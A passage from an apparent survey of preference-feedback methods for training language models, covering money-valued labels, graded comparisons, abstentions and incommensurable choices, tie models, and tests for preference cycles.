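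Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in mathematical and logical reasoning, where models trained on checkable answers often backtrack (stop, reconsider a step and try again). They used a language model to classify the backtracking of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and found that most of it didn't help with the problem at hand. But a model can't identify its wrong steps in advance, so frequent backtracking can be a good general policy even if it is usually unnecessary.

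They then picked two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both when given InstructGPT's labelling instructions and when simply asked which response was better.

The experiment confirms that direct answers win when both answers are right. By design, it excludes questions where backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong, so it can't show that backtracking's narrow losses outnumber its valuable wins in a real dataset. It also used an AI annotator rather than people. A developer who already knows that backtracking is useful can tell annotators not to penalise it, but this doesn't help with useful strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

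A more general remedy is to collect some numbers alongside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory under which the number of numerical judgements needs to grow only with the square of log m to keep distortion below a fixed limit, however many strategies there are. The numbers could mark especially poor answers or record how strong a particular preference is. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect numbers that reflect true value.

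### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but we can't say that a rating of 5 is five times as good as a rating of 1. Dollar amounts can also be compared across prompts, because a dollar is worth the same whether the prompt is a medical question or a request for a limerick.

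Training then fits the score gap to the stated sum w by minimising

$$\bigl(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\bigr)^2$$

where y′ is the better answer. A click for y′ under the Bradley–Terry loss always pushes the gap wider. Here the gap has a target, and the loss pulls it back if it overshoots. Replacing each score with DPO's log-probability expression gives a version that needs no separate reward model. If the stated sums equal the true differences in value and cover every prompt and pair of answers, the method is certain to find the best model.

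The researchers asked five annotators to state sums for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, drawn from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Annotators reported informally that naming a sum made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the losing answer to a question about data structures was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message that may have been introduced during data handling. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more informative.

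A model trained on the sums of money predicted held-out sums with 56% less squared error than one trained on the same comparisons without them, so the sums are not pure noise. But only the first model had trained on the kind of label used in the test, and some of the difference may come from the units, since Bradley–Terry scores are in log-odds, not money.

A better test is whether training on money labels leads to the model that people want. The researchers built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. Training on the money labels favoured the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the money labels led to an acceptable choice 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times (both counted as right when the annotator was indifferent). This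 is the most direct evidence that the format helps, but the same annotators named the sums and then judged the models, so they may simply have added up their three valuations.

The last experiment trained a full chatbot, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, on the real labels.

| Measure | DPO on comparisons | DPO on money labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer chosen, held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
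| Same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the number of wins was about the same, but more of them came from substance and fewer from style. The effects are small, however. The relative improvement on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, is 55%, but that is only 2.1 percentage points, and both chatbots lost the great majority of their contests with GPT-4. Arena-Hard also counts wins, so it doesn't measure whether the extra ones were important.

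Results were much stronger in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact value differences. Average reward was 50% higher with these labels than with DPO, and 2,000 training steps with them outperformed more than 14,000 steps of DPO. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth having even at ten times the price. That conclusion applies to labels without errors, and the modest results with real annotators suggest that their labels contained many.

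Nobody in the study paid anything, and people often name larger sums than they would actually pay. The ranking of models would stay the same if everyone exaggerated by the same factor on every prompt, but it would change if they exaggerated more on medical prompts than on others. Annotators will also offer nothing to correct a danger they have missed, so subject knowledge is as necessary for naming a sum as it is for choosing the better answer.

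### Graded comparisons

Verbal grades such as "slightly better" also record how strong a preference is, but until recently developers had no agreed way to train on them. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a fixed margin for each grade from the gap between the two answers' scores before computing the loss. The margin ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". For Llama 3, Meta collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded the pairs that received the other two.

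*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving the grades a numerical meaning, such as telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. The training loss then treats that label as three quarters of a win and one quarter of a loss, so the loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.1, where the predicted win rate is 75%.

The theory requires the expected grade to equal the true share of people who prefer the answer. Under that condition, grades reduce noise. If 80% of people prefer A, a binary label has an 80% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.16. With a middle grade of 0.5, an annotator could instead give a 1 with 60% probability and a 0.5 with 40% probability. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

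In experiments with two small language models, replacing binary labels with five grades raised accuracy on an outside benchmark from 77% to 81% for one model and from 82% to 86% for the other. Accuracy on data like the training set hardly changed. Liu and colleagues generated the labels from an existing reward model in a way that guaranteed the condition, so the experiments show how much such grades can help but didn't test whether people's grades would meet the condition.

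Grades defined this way still measure how widely people agree that one answer is better, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers the answer without the spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers the one without the dangerous dose, so both would get the top grade. The grades make win rates easier to estimate, but they don't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data determine what each grade means. Their model places thresholds along the score gap and learns them together with the scores:

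$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma\bigl(\zeta_k - (r_A - r_B)\bigr)$$

where ζ_k is the threshold between grade k and the next one up. Say there are five grades, from "B much better" to "A much better", with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts "A much better" 27% of the time, "A slightly better" 35%, "about equal" 20%, and one of the two grades in B's favour 18%.

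The researchers trained on two datasets in which people had used seven grades. With one dataset and model, the method made 282 errors on a benchmark where the plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. Its advantage over three older ways of using grades was less clear. The best version of the new method beat all three in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. It predicted the exact grade for only 29.7% of 448 test pairs, but came within one grade for 72.5%. The researchers also report that its errors were 87% smaller on average, but they measured this in score units, and a method that keeps its scores closer together will have smaller errors on this measure even if it is no better.

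Learned thresholds work well even when annotators are consistently generous or strict. In one experiment, moving every training label by one grade left accuracy about the same. But the thresholds are the same for all prompts, so a "much better" limerick counts as much as a "much better" answer about drug doses. The grades reflect differences in importance between prompts only if annotators considered importance when grading.

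### When dropping the grades works better

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that ignoring how strongly one item beat another can give a more accurate ranking. They score each item by adding up its results, which are either graded (for example, +2 for a strong win and −1 for a slight loss) or binary (+1 for any win and −1 for any loss). Given enough comparisons, the chance of ranking two items wrongly falls faster with binary results.

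The explanation lies in how their model generates grades. The chance of a result k, positive for a win and negative for a loss, is proportional to

$$e^{\,\phi(\mathrm{sign}(k)\,\gamma)\,+\,\psi(k)}$$

Here γ is the true difference between the items, φ is an increasing function, and ψ(k) sets how common each size of result is. The true difference affects only which item wins. Once the winner is known, a strong win is just as likely when the items are nearly equal as when they are far apart, so the size of the grade adds no information about the true difference.

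Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and each win has size 1 or 4 with equal probability. After 100 comparisons, the binary total ranks B first about 2% of the time, and the graded total does so about 4% of the time. If B's wins instead always have size 1, while A's are still 1 or 4, the grades become informative, and 15 graded comparisons give as much certainty as 100 binary ones.

Xu and colleagues support their model with basketball results, film ratings and AI ratings of chatbot answers, in all of which large margins are rarer than small ones. That pattern doesn't show that margins are unrelated to true differences. In basketball, one would expect strong teams to beat weak ones by more points. They also tested both methods on film ratings, and binary results predicted held-out preferences better. But the test counted only which of two films a user rated higher, which is what the binary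 total estimates. A film that most people like slightly better would do well on this test even if a few people hate it.

The two results are compatible. Grades help when their size follows the true difference, as Liu and colleagues assume, but make a simple total worse when it doesn't. A developer can check whether grades contain information by having a second annotator judge a sample of pairs. If they do, the second annotator should confirm "much better" verdicts more often than "slightly better" ones, whereas Xu and colleagues' model predicts that both would be confirmed equally often.

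Whether grades are needed also depends on what the results are for. When Cohere evaluated its Command A model, annotators chose among five grades. *Command A* (2025) reports that using the grades in the win rate didn't change the ranking of the models, though the finer scale made annotators more confident in their choices. Binary results are often enough for a ranking, but a developer can't use them, however many there are, to work out how many better limericks are worth one safer dose.

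Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, in *ResponseRank*, infer the strength of a preference from signals such as response times and agreement between annotators, instead of asking for it directly. They describe these signals as noisy and confounded. An annotator may choose slowly because two answers are close, or because they are long. *GOPO* (2026) trains the policy on the rank of each reward instead of its size, on the grounds that comparisons never justified the size. This keeps the policy from optimizing for meaningless gaps between rewards, but it can't supply the missing information about which gaps are large.

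### Annotators who use the scale differently

Any format that asks for a number or a grade assumes that different people mean the same thing by it. In a set of expert ratings of aesthetic quality on a scale from 1 to 5, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave the extreme scores, 1 or 5, only 10% of the time, and another gave them 81% of the time. (Annotators agreed more with each other when they compared items in pairs.)

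If the same person rates both answers, subtracting one score from the other cancels out any general tendency to be generous, but differences in how widely annotators spread their scores remain. An annotator who uses mostly 1 and 5 produces gaps of 4 where a more cautious colleague produces gaps of 1, and so has several times as much influence on training.

The usual correction is to divide each annotator's values by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with the sums of money. This works if all annotators see a similar mix of prompts. If one annotator judges only medical answers and another only limericks, dividing by the standard deviation makes a typical medical error count as much as a typical bad rhyme, which is the mistake that cardinal feedback was meant to prevent. Developers should therefore assign prompts to annotators at random before rescaling. If medical answers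 have to go to specialists, developers can also have all annotators value a small shared set of pairs, including both dangerous and trivial errors, and use those pairs to put everyone on the same scale.

AI annotators have a related problem, because how closely their scores match human ones depends on the grading scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match on a scale from 0 to 5. A developer who changes the scale partway through a project may therefore change the labels, even with the same AI annotator and the same answers.

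## Letting annotators report that they cannot choose

Grades and sums of money record how strong a preference is, but they work only if the annotator has a preference or finds the answers equally good. Sometimes neither is true. An annotator comparing two answers to the headache question may be in any of four states.

| State | Example | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | One answer gives a dangerous dose | It is already settled |
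| Indifference | Both answers give the same advice in different words | Nothing needs to, since either will do |
| Uncertainty about the facts | The doses differ and the annotator doesn't know which is right | A reference book or a pharmacist |
| Conflict between values | One answer lists every risk and may frighten an anxious reader, while the other is short and calming but leaves out the rare risks | Not facts alone |

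If the form requires a choice, it records all four states as the same kind of click. Over many clicks, the last three often produce a split near 50–50, so the two answers get about equal scores. Equal scores are right when annotators are indifferent, but when they are uncertain, equal scores can hide the fact that one answer is much better, as in Xing's "hard because hidden" cases. When annotators are torn between values, equal scores imply that a slight improvement to either answer would tip the choice, but often it wouldn't.

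### Neither better nor equal

The usual example of such a conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case to explain the small improvement argument.

1. The student has thought the matter through and prefers neither option.
2. Suppose he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had assumed. Fighting is now a better option than it was.
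3. If fighting and staying had been equally good before, fighting would now have to be better than staying.
4. The student still prefers neither, so the two options were not equally good.

Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Wang cites Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) for the test. Anyone who finds two options incommensurable has incomplete preferences, and completeness is one of the axioms behind Whitfill and Slocum's formula for ranking models. Without completeness, a developer can't always compare two models by calculating a total for each and picking the larger.

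The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation between options, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when their values are similar but cannot be measured precisely against each other. Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily between such options is never quite permissible. Wang disagrees, arguing that tossing a coin would be wrong for Sartre's student but is a perfectly good way to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

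Paul Forrester defends the view that hard choices are only a kind of ignorance, so that one option really is better, or the two are equal, and the student can't tell. Someone who can't see which of two jars holds more sweets still won't be able to after you add a sweet to one of them, and nobody concludes that the jars are incommensurable. Wang replies that the choice would stay hard even if the student knew exactly what would follow from each option. That rules out ignorance of the consequences as the explanation, but the student might still not know how much each consequence matters. Wang rejects Forrester's view without trying to refute it. John Broome holds instead that incommensurability is vagueness. On one reading, "better than" has no sharp boundary, just as "tall" has none, and the student's options are borderline cases.

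On all three views, a person can know the relevant facts and still be unable to rank two answers, and recording the answers as equal would misreport what that person thinks. The views disagree about whether a wiser judge could find the right ranking, so the dispute matters to someone collecting feedback mainly when deciding whether to pay for such a judge.

### Why no single score fits

Answer A lists every risk, answer B is short and calming, and A+ is A with a clearer opening sentence. Annotators split 50–50 between A and B. They split the same way between A+ and B, because a clearer opening doesn't change whether an anxious reader needs the full list. But they choose A+ over A 95% of the time.

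The log-odds of A+ over A are 2.94, and those of A over B and of B over A+ are both zero. They sum to 2.94 around the loop, so the comparisons fail the loop test and no Bradley–Terry scores fit them exactly. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. Under these scores, A+ beats B 66% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the three answers start out equally likely, the trained policy gives A+ a probability of 99.9% and B about 0.1%, although annotators chose B in half of its comparisons.

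The same win rates can arise even when no individual annotator is conflicted. If half the annotators always want the full list and the other half always want the short answer, each annotator has a complete ranking, and the two halves simply disagree. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to give all three comparisons to the same person and let them decline to choose.

A set of utility functions can represent what one score can't. The rule is that a person prefers X to Y only if every function in the set agrees:

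$$X \succ Y \iff u(X) > u(Y)\ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

Suppose an annotator cares about both warnings and brevity, and considers it reasonable to give 60% of the weight to either one and 40% to the other. The annotator then has two utility functions, one for each weighting.

| Answer | Warnings | Brevity | Value if warnings get 60% | Value if brevity gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
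| A, slightly shorter | 8 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| A, much shorter | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

The slightly shorter version scores higher than A on both functions, so the annotator prefers it to A. It scores higher than B on only one, so choosing between it and B is still hard. The much shorter version scores higher than B on both, so the annotator can choose it without difficulty. A large enough improvement to one option therefore ends the incommensurability.

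Wang takes this account from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the functions to a jury inside one person's head, in which each juror holds a permissible ranking. The drawback is that the account leaves some choices open. A chatbot still has to send a reply, so it needs a further rule for cases where the jurors disagree, such as asking the user how much detail they want.

### Why optimisers can't tell hard choices from ties

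Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices. Most of them add up their objectives with fixed weights, as a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress when it picks a path. A weighted sum always yields a winner or an exact tie, so using one assumes that preferences are complete. The same is true of reward models that output a single number.

Computing a Pareto front seems to avoid the need to weigh objectives against each other. An option is on the front if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In one study Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers. They plotted the rules that offered the best trade-offs between deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

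But being on the Pareto front doesn't determine how two options compare overall. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, since eating the cake is better on one objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Equal options can also be on the front. A shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and each bundle has more of one fruit. The front would look the same if the shopper found the bundles incommensurable. Measuring how evenly a policy spreads its probability doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a 50–50 spread can come from ignorance or equality as well as from conflict.

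Preference data have the same gap. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona, they may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or started with no preference and reasoned their way to one. Wang points out that a model trained on the choice can't distinguish these cases.

Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the agent flags the choice as hard. The ensemble implements the idea of a set of utility functions, and it passes the small improvement test because slightly improving one option won't make all the models agree. The proposal is a concept that Wang hasn't built.

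A developer has to decide how much the weights may differ across the ensemble, and this determines how many choices count as hard. Reward models trained separately on the same data also disagree where the data are sparse, so their disagreement may reflect a lack of data rather than a hard choice. The ensemble matches Wang's idea only if its members differ because a developer chose a range of defensible weights. Even then, it will label most ties between dissimilar options as hard choices, because two options that score equally under one set of weights seldom do under another.

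Before Wang, Bryce Goodman argued in 2021 that hard choices set a "hard limit" on decision-making AI, and Chang proposed that a machine facing one should stop and wait for a human. Wang agrees that their question is important but makes several objections. Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI is meant, and Goodman covers only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. Neither explains why machines must recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Chang also defines hard choices by the reasons an agent responds to, and in Wang's view no existing AI responds to reasons. Finally, Wang objects that a car that hands every hard choice back to its driver is dangerous. This objection is weaker for chatbots, which can usually stop safely to describe both options and ask.

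Wang grants that a language model will readily call a choice hard if asked, but regards this as predicting what people would say rather than weighing the options. A good prediction may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which answers people would find incommensurable. Wang's more serious, practical objection is that such a model would need labels, and ordinary respondents can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

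### How often people can't choose

People often decline to choose when they have that option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In a first study of 15 such questions, 60 participants had to pick a patient, while 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip 30% of the time.

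Developers commonly discard such answers or count each as half a vote for both sides, but neither method reproduced the results from the group that had to choose. In that group, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. In the other group, the figure was 89% with the coin flips discarded and 77% with them split. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.

In one comparison, the only difference between the two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who could toss a coin did so. A reward model trained on the forced choices would learn a large score gap from a difference that most people didn't want to act on.

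A second study, with 40 comparisons per person, tested several explanations. People might toss a coin because the patients seem about equally deserving, because both seem very deserving, or because each is better in some respect. Of the 106 participants who ever used the coin, the first explanation was the best fit for 29 and the second for 22. A strict model of conflict, in which people choose only when one patient is better in every respect, was the best fit for nobody. This is evidence against the strict model more than against conflict in general, since a person can feel torn and still accept some trade-offs. The researchers also suspect that some participants used the coin to avoid a difficult decision or responsibility for it.

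Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, looked for indecision in what people say while choosing. They used 20 interviews from Keswani and colleagues' *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which each participant talked through three comparisons between kidney patients. One participant, choosing between ten more years of life for a parent and twenty for someone without dependants, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

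Flanigan and Si, with help from a language model, marked signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, self-correction and discomfort. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 interviews had signs on two or more of the three comparisons. The count of 18 probably overestimates how many people were unable to choose, because people who think aloud often hedge on the way to a firm decision. Kidney allocation is also harder than most of what annotators see, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chatbot data.

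### What forcing a choice costs

Flanigan and Si's own model explains indecision by keeping the evidence for each side separate. Each of a person's priorities, weighted by its importance, adds to the case for A or to the case for B. Call the totals s_A and s_B. The model then uses their sum and their difference:

$$r = s_A + s_B, \qquad \kappa = s_A - s_B$$

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the sum r of the two totals is below a threshold, because little is at stake. If r is above it but the difference κ, divided by r, is below a second threshold, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference. Totals of 0.06 and 0.01 differ by 0.05, as do totals of 0.45 and 0.40, so the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference, treats the two cases alike. With both thresholds at 0.25, Flanigan and Si's model classifies the first case as indifference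 and the second as conflict. It has no separate state for uncertainty about the facts.

They used the model to simulate what happens when people must choose even without a clear preference. Each simulated decision offered five candidates with five features. A simulated person weighted the features, and a learning algorithm tried to infer the weights by asking for the most informative pairwise comparisons. The algorithm assumed that every answer followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the person's answers did so only when they had a clear preference. The researchers repeated this for 40 sets of weights.

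| What the undecided person does | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important feature that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest such difference. Forcing annotators to choose hardly affects the average loss, because the learned weights point in roughly the right direction even when individual weights are wrong. The worst case is the set of candidates, out of all possible sets, for which the error causes the largest loss. A random user is unlikely to encounter it, but developers can't ignore it, because a policy trained to find high-scoring answers may drift towards cases where the score is wrong.

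These percentages measure loss using a weighted sum of everything the person cares about. If the person's values are incommensurable, no such sum is the correct standard. Flanigan and Si avoid claiming that the person wants the option with the highest sum.

They also simulated people who could report indecision, and the algorithm usually learned their weights much faster. At thresholds of 0.4, the total error in the five weights (which can't exceed 2) was 0.014 after 100 questions, compared with 0.16 for ideal forced answers and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded every undecided answer. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% and 1.8%. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced, which few sets of weights would predict. Letting people report indifference and conflict separately was hardly better than offering one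 general "undecided" answer.

The advantage disappeared at the highest thresholds, where the simulated person was undecided about almost everything and each report ruled out few possibilities. Forced answers did better there, but only under the generous assumption that people without a preference still answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

The simulation also favours reporting in two other ways. The simulated people never make mistakes when they report indifference, so each report gives the algorithm an exact limit on the weights. The algorithm also picks its own questions, while most preference datasets consist of pairs that nobody chose for this purpose. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain with real annotators.

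### Training on ties

Most forms that allow a third answer offer only "tie", and statisticians worked out how to include ties long before chatbots. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, compare the two best-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge can't perceive very small differences, so an answer wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

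$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

The chance of a tie is whatever remains after both answers' chances of winning. Davidson, in 1970, instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A \text{ beats } B)\,P(B \text{ beats } A)}$$

Here ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues calibrate both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. At a score gap of 3, Rao and Kupper's model then predicts that the better answer wins 87% of the time and ties 11%, while Davidson's predicts 67% and 30%. With ties excluded, the odds that the better answer wins are 20 to 1 in Davidson's model, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, and 53 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's.

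In both models a tie pulls the two scores together, which suits indifference but not conflict. If there is no noise and responses tie whenever their scores differ by at most 1, then with scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+, A+ beats A and both tie with B. A tie model can therefore represent one small improvement that leaves the choice against B unsettled. A further improved version that annotators clearly prefer to A+ must score above 2.2, which is more than 1 above B, so the model predicts that it beats B. But a person torn between warnings and brevity may still be undecided. In the earlier table, shortening A so that its brevity score rises from 3 to 3.5 and then to 4 clearly improves it twice, and neither improvement settles the choice against B. Two or more clear improvements in a row that leave someone undecided are therefore better evidence of incommensurability than one, which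 difficulty detecting small differences in quality could explain.

Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO training for translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one answer in each near-tie as the winner, got worse at the task, but versions built on the two tie models did not. The extra pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point. An automatic quality measure or an earlier DPO model had scored the two answers in each pair almost alike, so the result concerns indifference.

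Liu and colleagues treat a tie as they do their other grades, counting it as half a win for each answer. They object that Rao and Kupper's model adds a setting to tune and predicts ties, which a reward model doesn't need to do. With the number of training pairs held constant, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on similar data by about one percentage point for each of two small models. On an outside benchmark, one model gained almost two points and the other hardly changed. When every pair was a tie, training collapsed, because giving all answers the same score fits such data perfectly. An existing reward model supplied the labels here too, so the ties did not come from annotators who could not choose.

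A developer can also check whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The spread matters because a reward model that greatly prefers "red" to "green" would train a chatbot to stop saying "green". In mid-2025 the best models scored about 90 out of 100 on these prompts, and the model that led the benchmark overall scored 81. The correct answers are equivalent by design, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles hard choices well.

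Even a real tie between two answers is only weak evidence that the chatbots that wrote them are equally good. Users of Chatbot Arena declare a draw in 30% to 40% of contests, and the rating system treats each draw as a sign that the two chatbots are about equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later contests 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though those contests included draws. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy queries and 35% more likely on those with the most objective answers, while the closeness of the chatbots' ratings made little difference. Two answers to an easy question can be equally good even when one chatbot is much better than the other.

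### Annotators who abstain to save effort

An annotator paid by the item can finish faster by clicking "cannot choose" without reading. Flanigan and Si mention this risk but didn't simulate it. Tang and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. If users declared draws mainly to escape difficult comparisons, draws should be most common on difficult queries, but they were most common on the easiest. These results wouldn't reveal a steady rate of careless draws across all queries, though, and they come from Arena users, who are not paid annotators.

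The damage from careless abstentions depends on how the developer treats them. Suppose careful annotators would choose the better answer 95% of the time, but 30% of all responses are careless abstentions. If the developer counts each abstention as half a win for each answer, the better answer's observed win rate falls to 81.5% and the score gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.5. Discarding the abstentions preserves the gap, as long as carelessness is equally common on all pairs. But in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney study, discarding genuine indecision exaggerated the majority. The developer therefore needs to know which kind of abstention is more common. Mixing in pairs where one answer is plainly better can help, because an annotator who often abstains on those is not torn between values.

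It also helps to make abstaining take as long as choosing. Annotators who abstain could be asked to pick a reason from "equally good", "I would need to check a fact" and "each is better in a way that matters". Christiano and colleagues' early form already separated "equally good" from "unable to compare". The options need careful wording, since "flip a coin" suggests fairness between patients but would make little sense for chatbot answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tried several wordings on language models, including "Both patients deserve the kidney".

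Wang doubts that respondents can tell these states apart, and the same doubt applies to any such list, but the developer can check the answers on a sample. Annotators who report a missing fact should be able to choose once they have it. If annotators report a conflict, the developer can improve one answer slightly, confirm that they prefer the new version to the old, and ask them to choose again. If they now choose the improved answer over the other one, the original two were probably about equal.

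## Testing for preference cycles and modelling them

A person who can't choose between two answers leaves a gap in their ranking. A preference cycle is harder to represent with a single score per answer. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any three scores will get at least one of these comparisons wrong. Cycles can come from one person, or from a group whose members each have consistent preferences.

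### Two ways to get a cycle

Suppose one annotator compares three answers to the headache question.

| Answer | Warnings | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |

The annotator doesn't think one more warning is worth two more sentences, so A beats B and B beats C. But A has two fewer warnings than C, which looks like a serious omission, so C beats A. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) describes the general condition, which is that the options have several features and different features decide different comparisons.

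In a group, nobody has to switch between features. Each of these three annotators has a complete ranking.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | C | A | B |
| Busy parent | A | B | C |
| Patient | B | C | A |

In a group of three people, two can prefer A to B, two B to C, and two C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet set it out formally in 1785, and it is now called the voting paradox.

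One person can also behave like Condorcet's voters by ranking the answers differently on different days. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalyzed Tversky's data and those of more than twenty other studies. They argued, against Tversky, that many apparent cycles are only variation in people's choices, because each person has a transitive ranking at any moment but that ranking changes.

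This account has a limit that one can check. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So for any mixture of rankings, in any proportions,

$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2$$

Condorcet's three voters reach the upper limit exactly, with three win rates of two-thirds. Three win rates of 70% would exceed it, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain them.

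### Error or fact

The usual argument for treating a cycle as an error is that it makes a person exploitable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, ending up with the original answer and less money. Most researchers working on AI judges also regard cycles as errors. Chawla and colleagues describe earlier studies as treating them as a reliability problem to correct, for example by finding the single ranking that fits best.

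That reasoning doesn't apply to Condorcet's voters. None of them has made a mistake, and a developer who deletes the "C over A" judgements to get a consistent ranking discards what the nurse and the patient said on that question. How to handle a cycle depends on its cause. Collecting more judgements will remove a cycle that is only noise, and checking a reference book will remove one that comes from a factual error. If the cycle is in one person's choices, the developer can show the person all three answers together and ask whether they stand by all three judgements.

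### A test of strong stochastic transitivity

The loop test asks whether win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity, asks whether they could come from any single ordering with the same independent noise on every option. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

If the first two rates are both 73%, this test requires the third to be at least 73%, while the loop test requires about 88%. A third rate of 80% therefore fails the loop test but passes this one, because a curve with a different shape from the logistic could fit all three rates.

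Chawla and colleagues turn the condition into a test, adapting a method from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024).

1. Collect repeated judgements of every pair, in both orders and with several wordings of the question.
2. Sort the options by their Borda count (average win rate).
3. Take every set of three options in that order. Record how far the win rate of the first over the third falls short of the larger of the other two win rates, or zero if it doesn't fall short. Average these shortfalls.
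4. Fit a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between the two Borda counts. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls and passes through 50% at a gap of zero.
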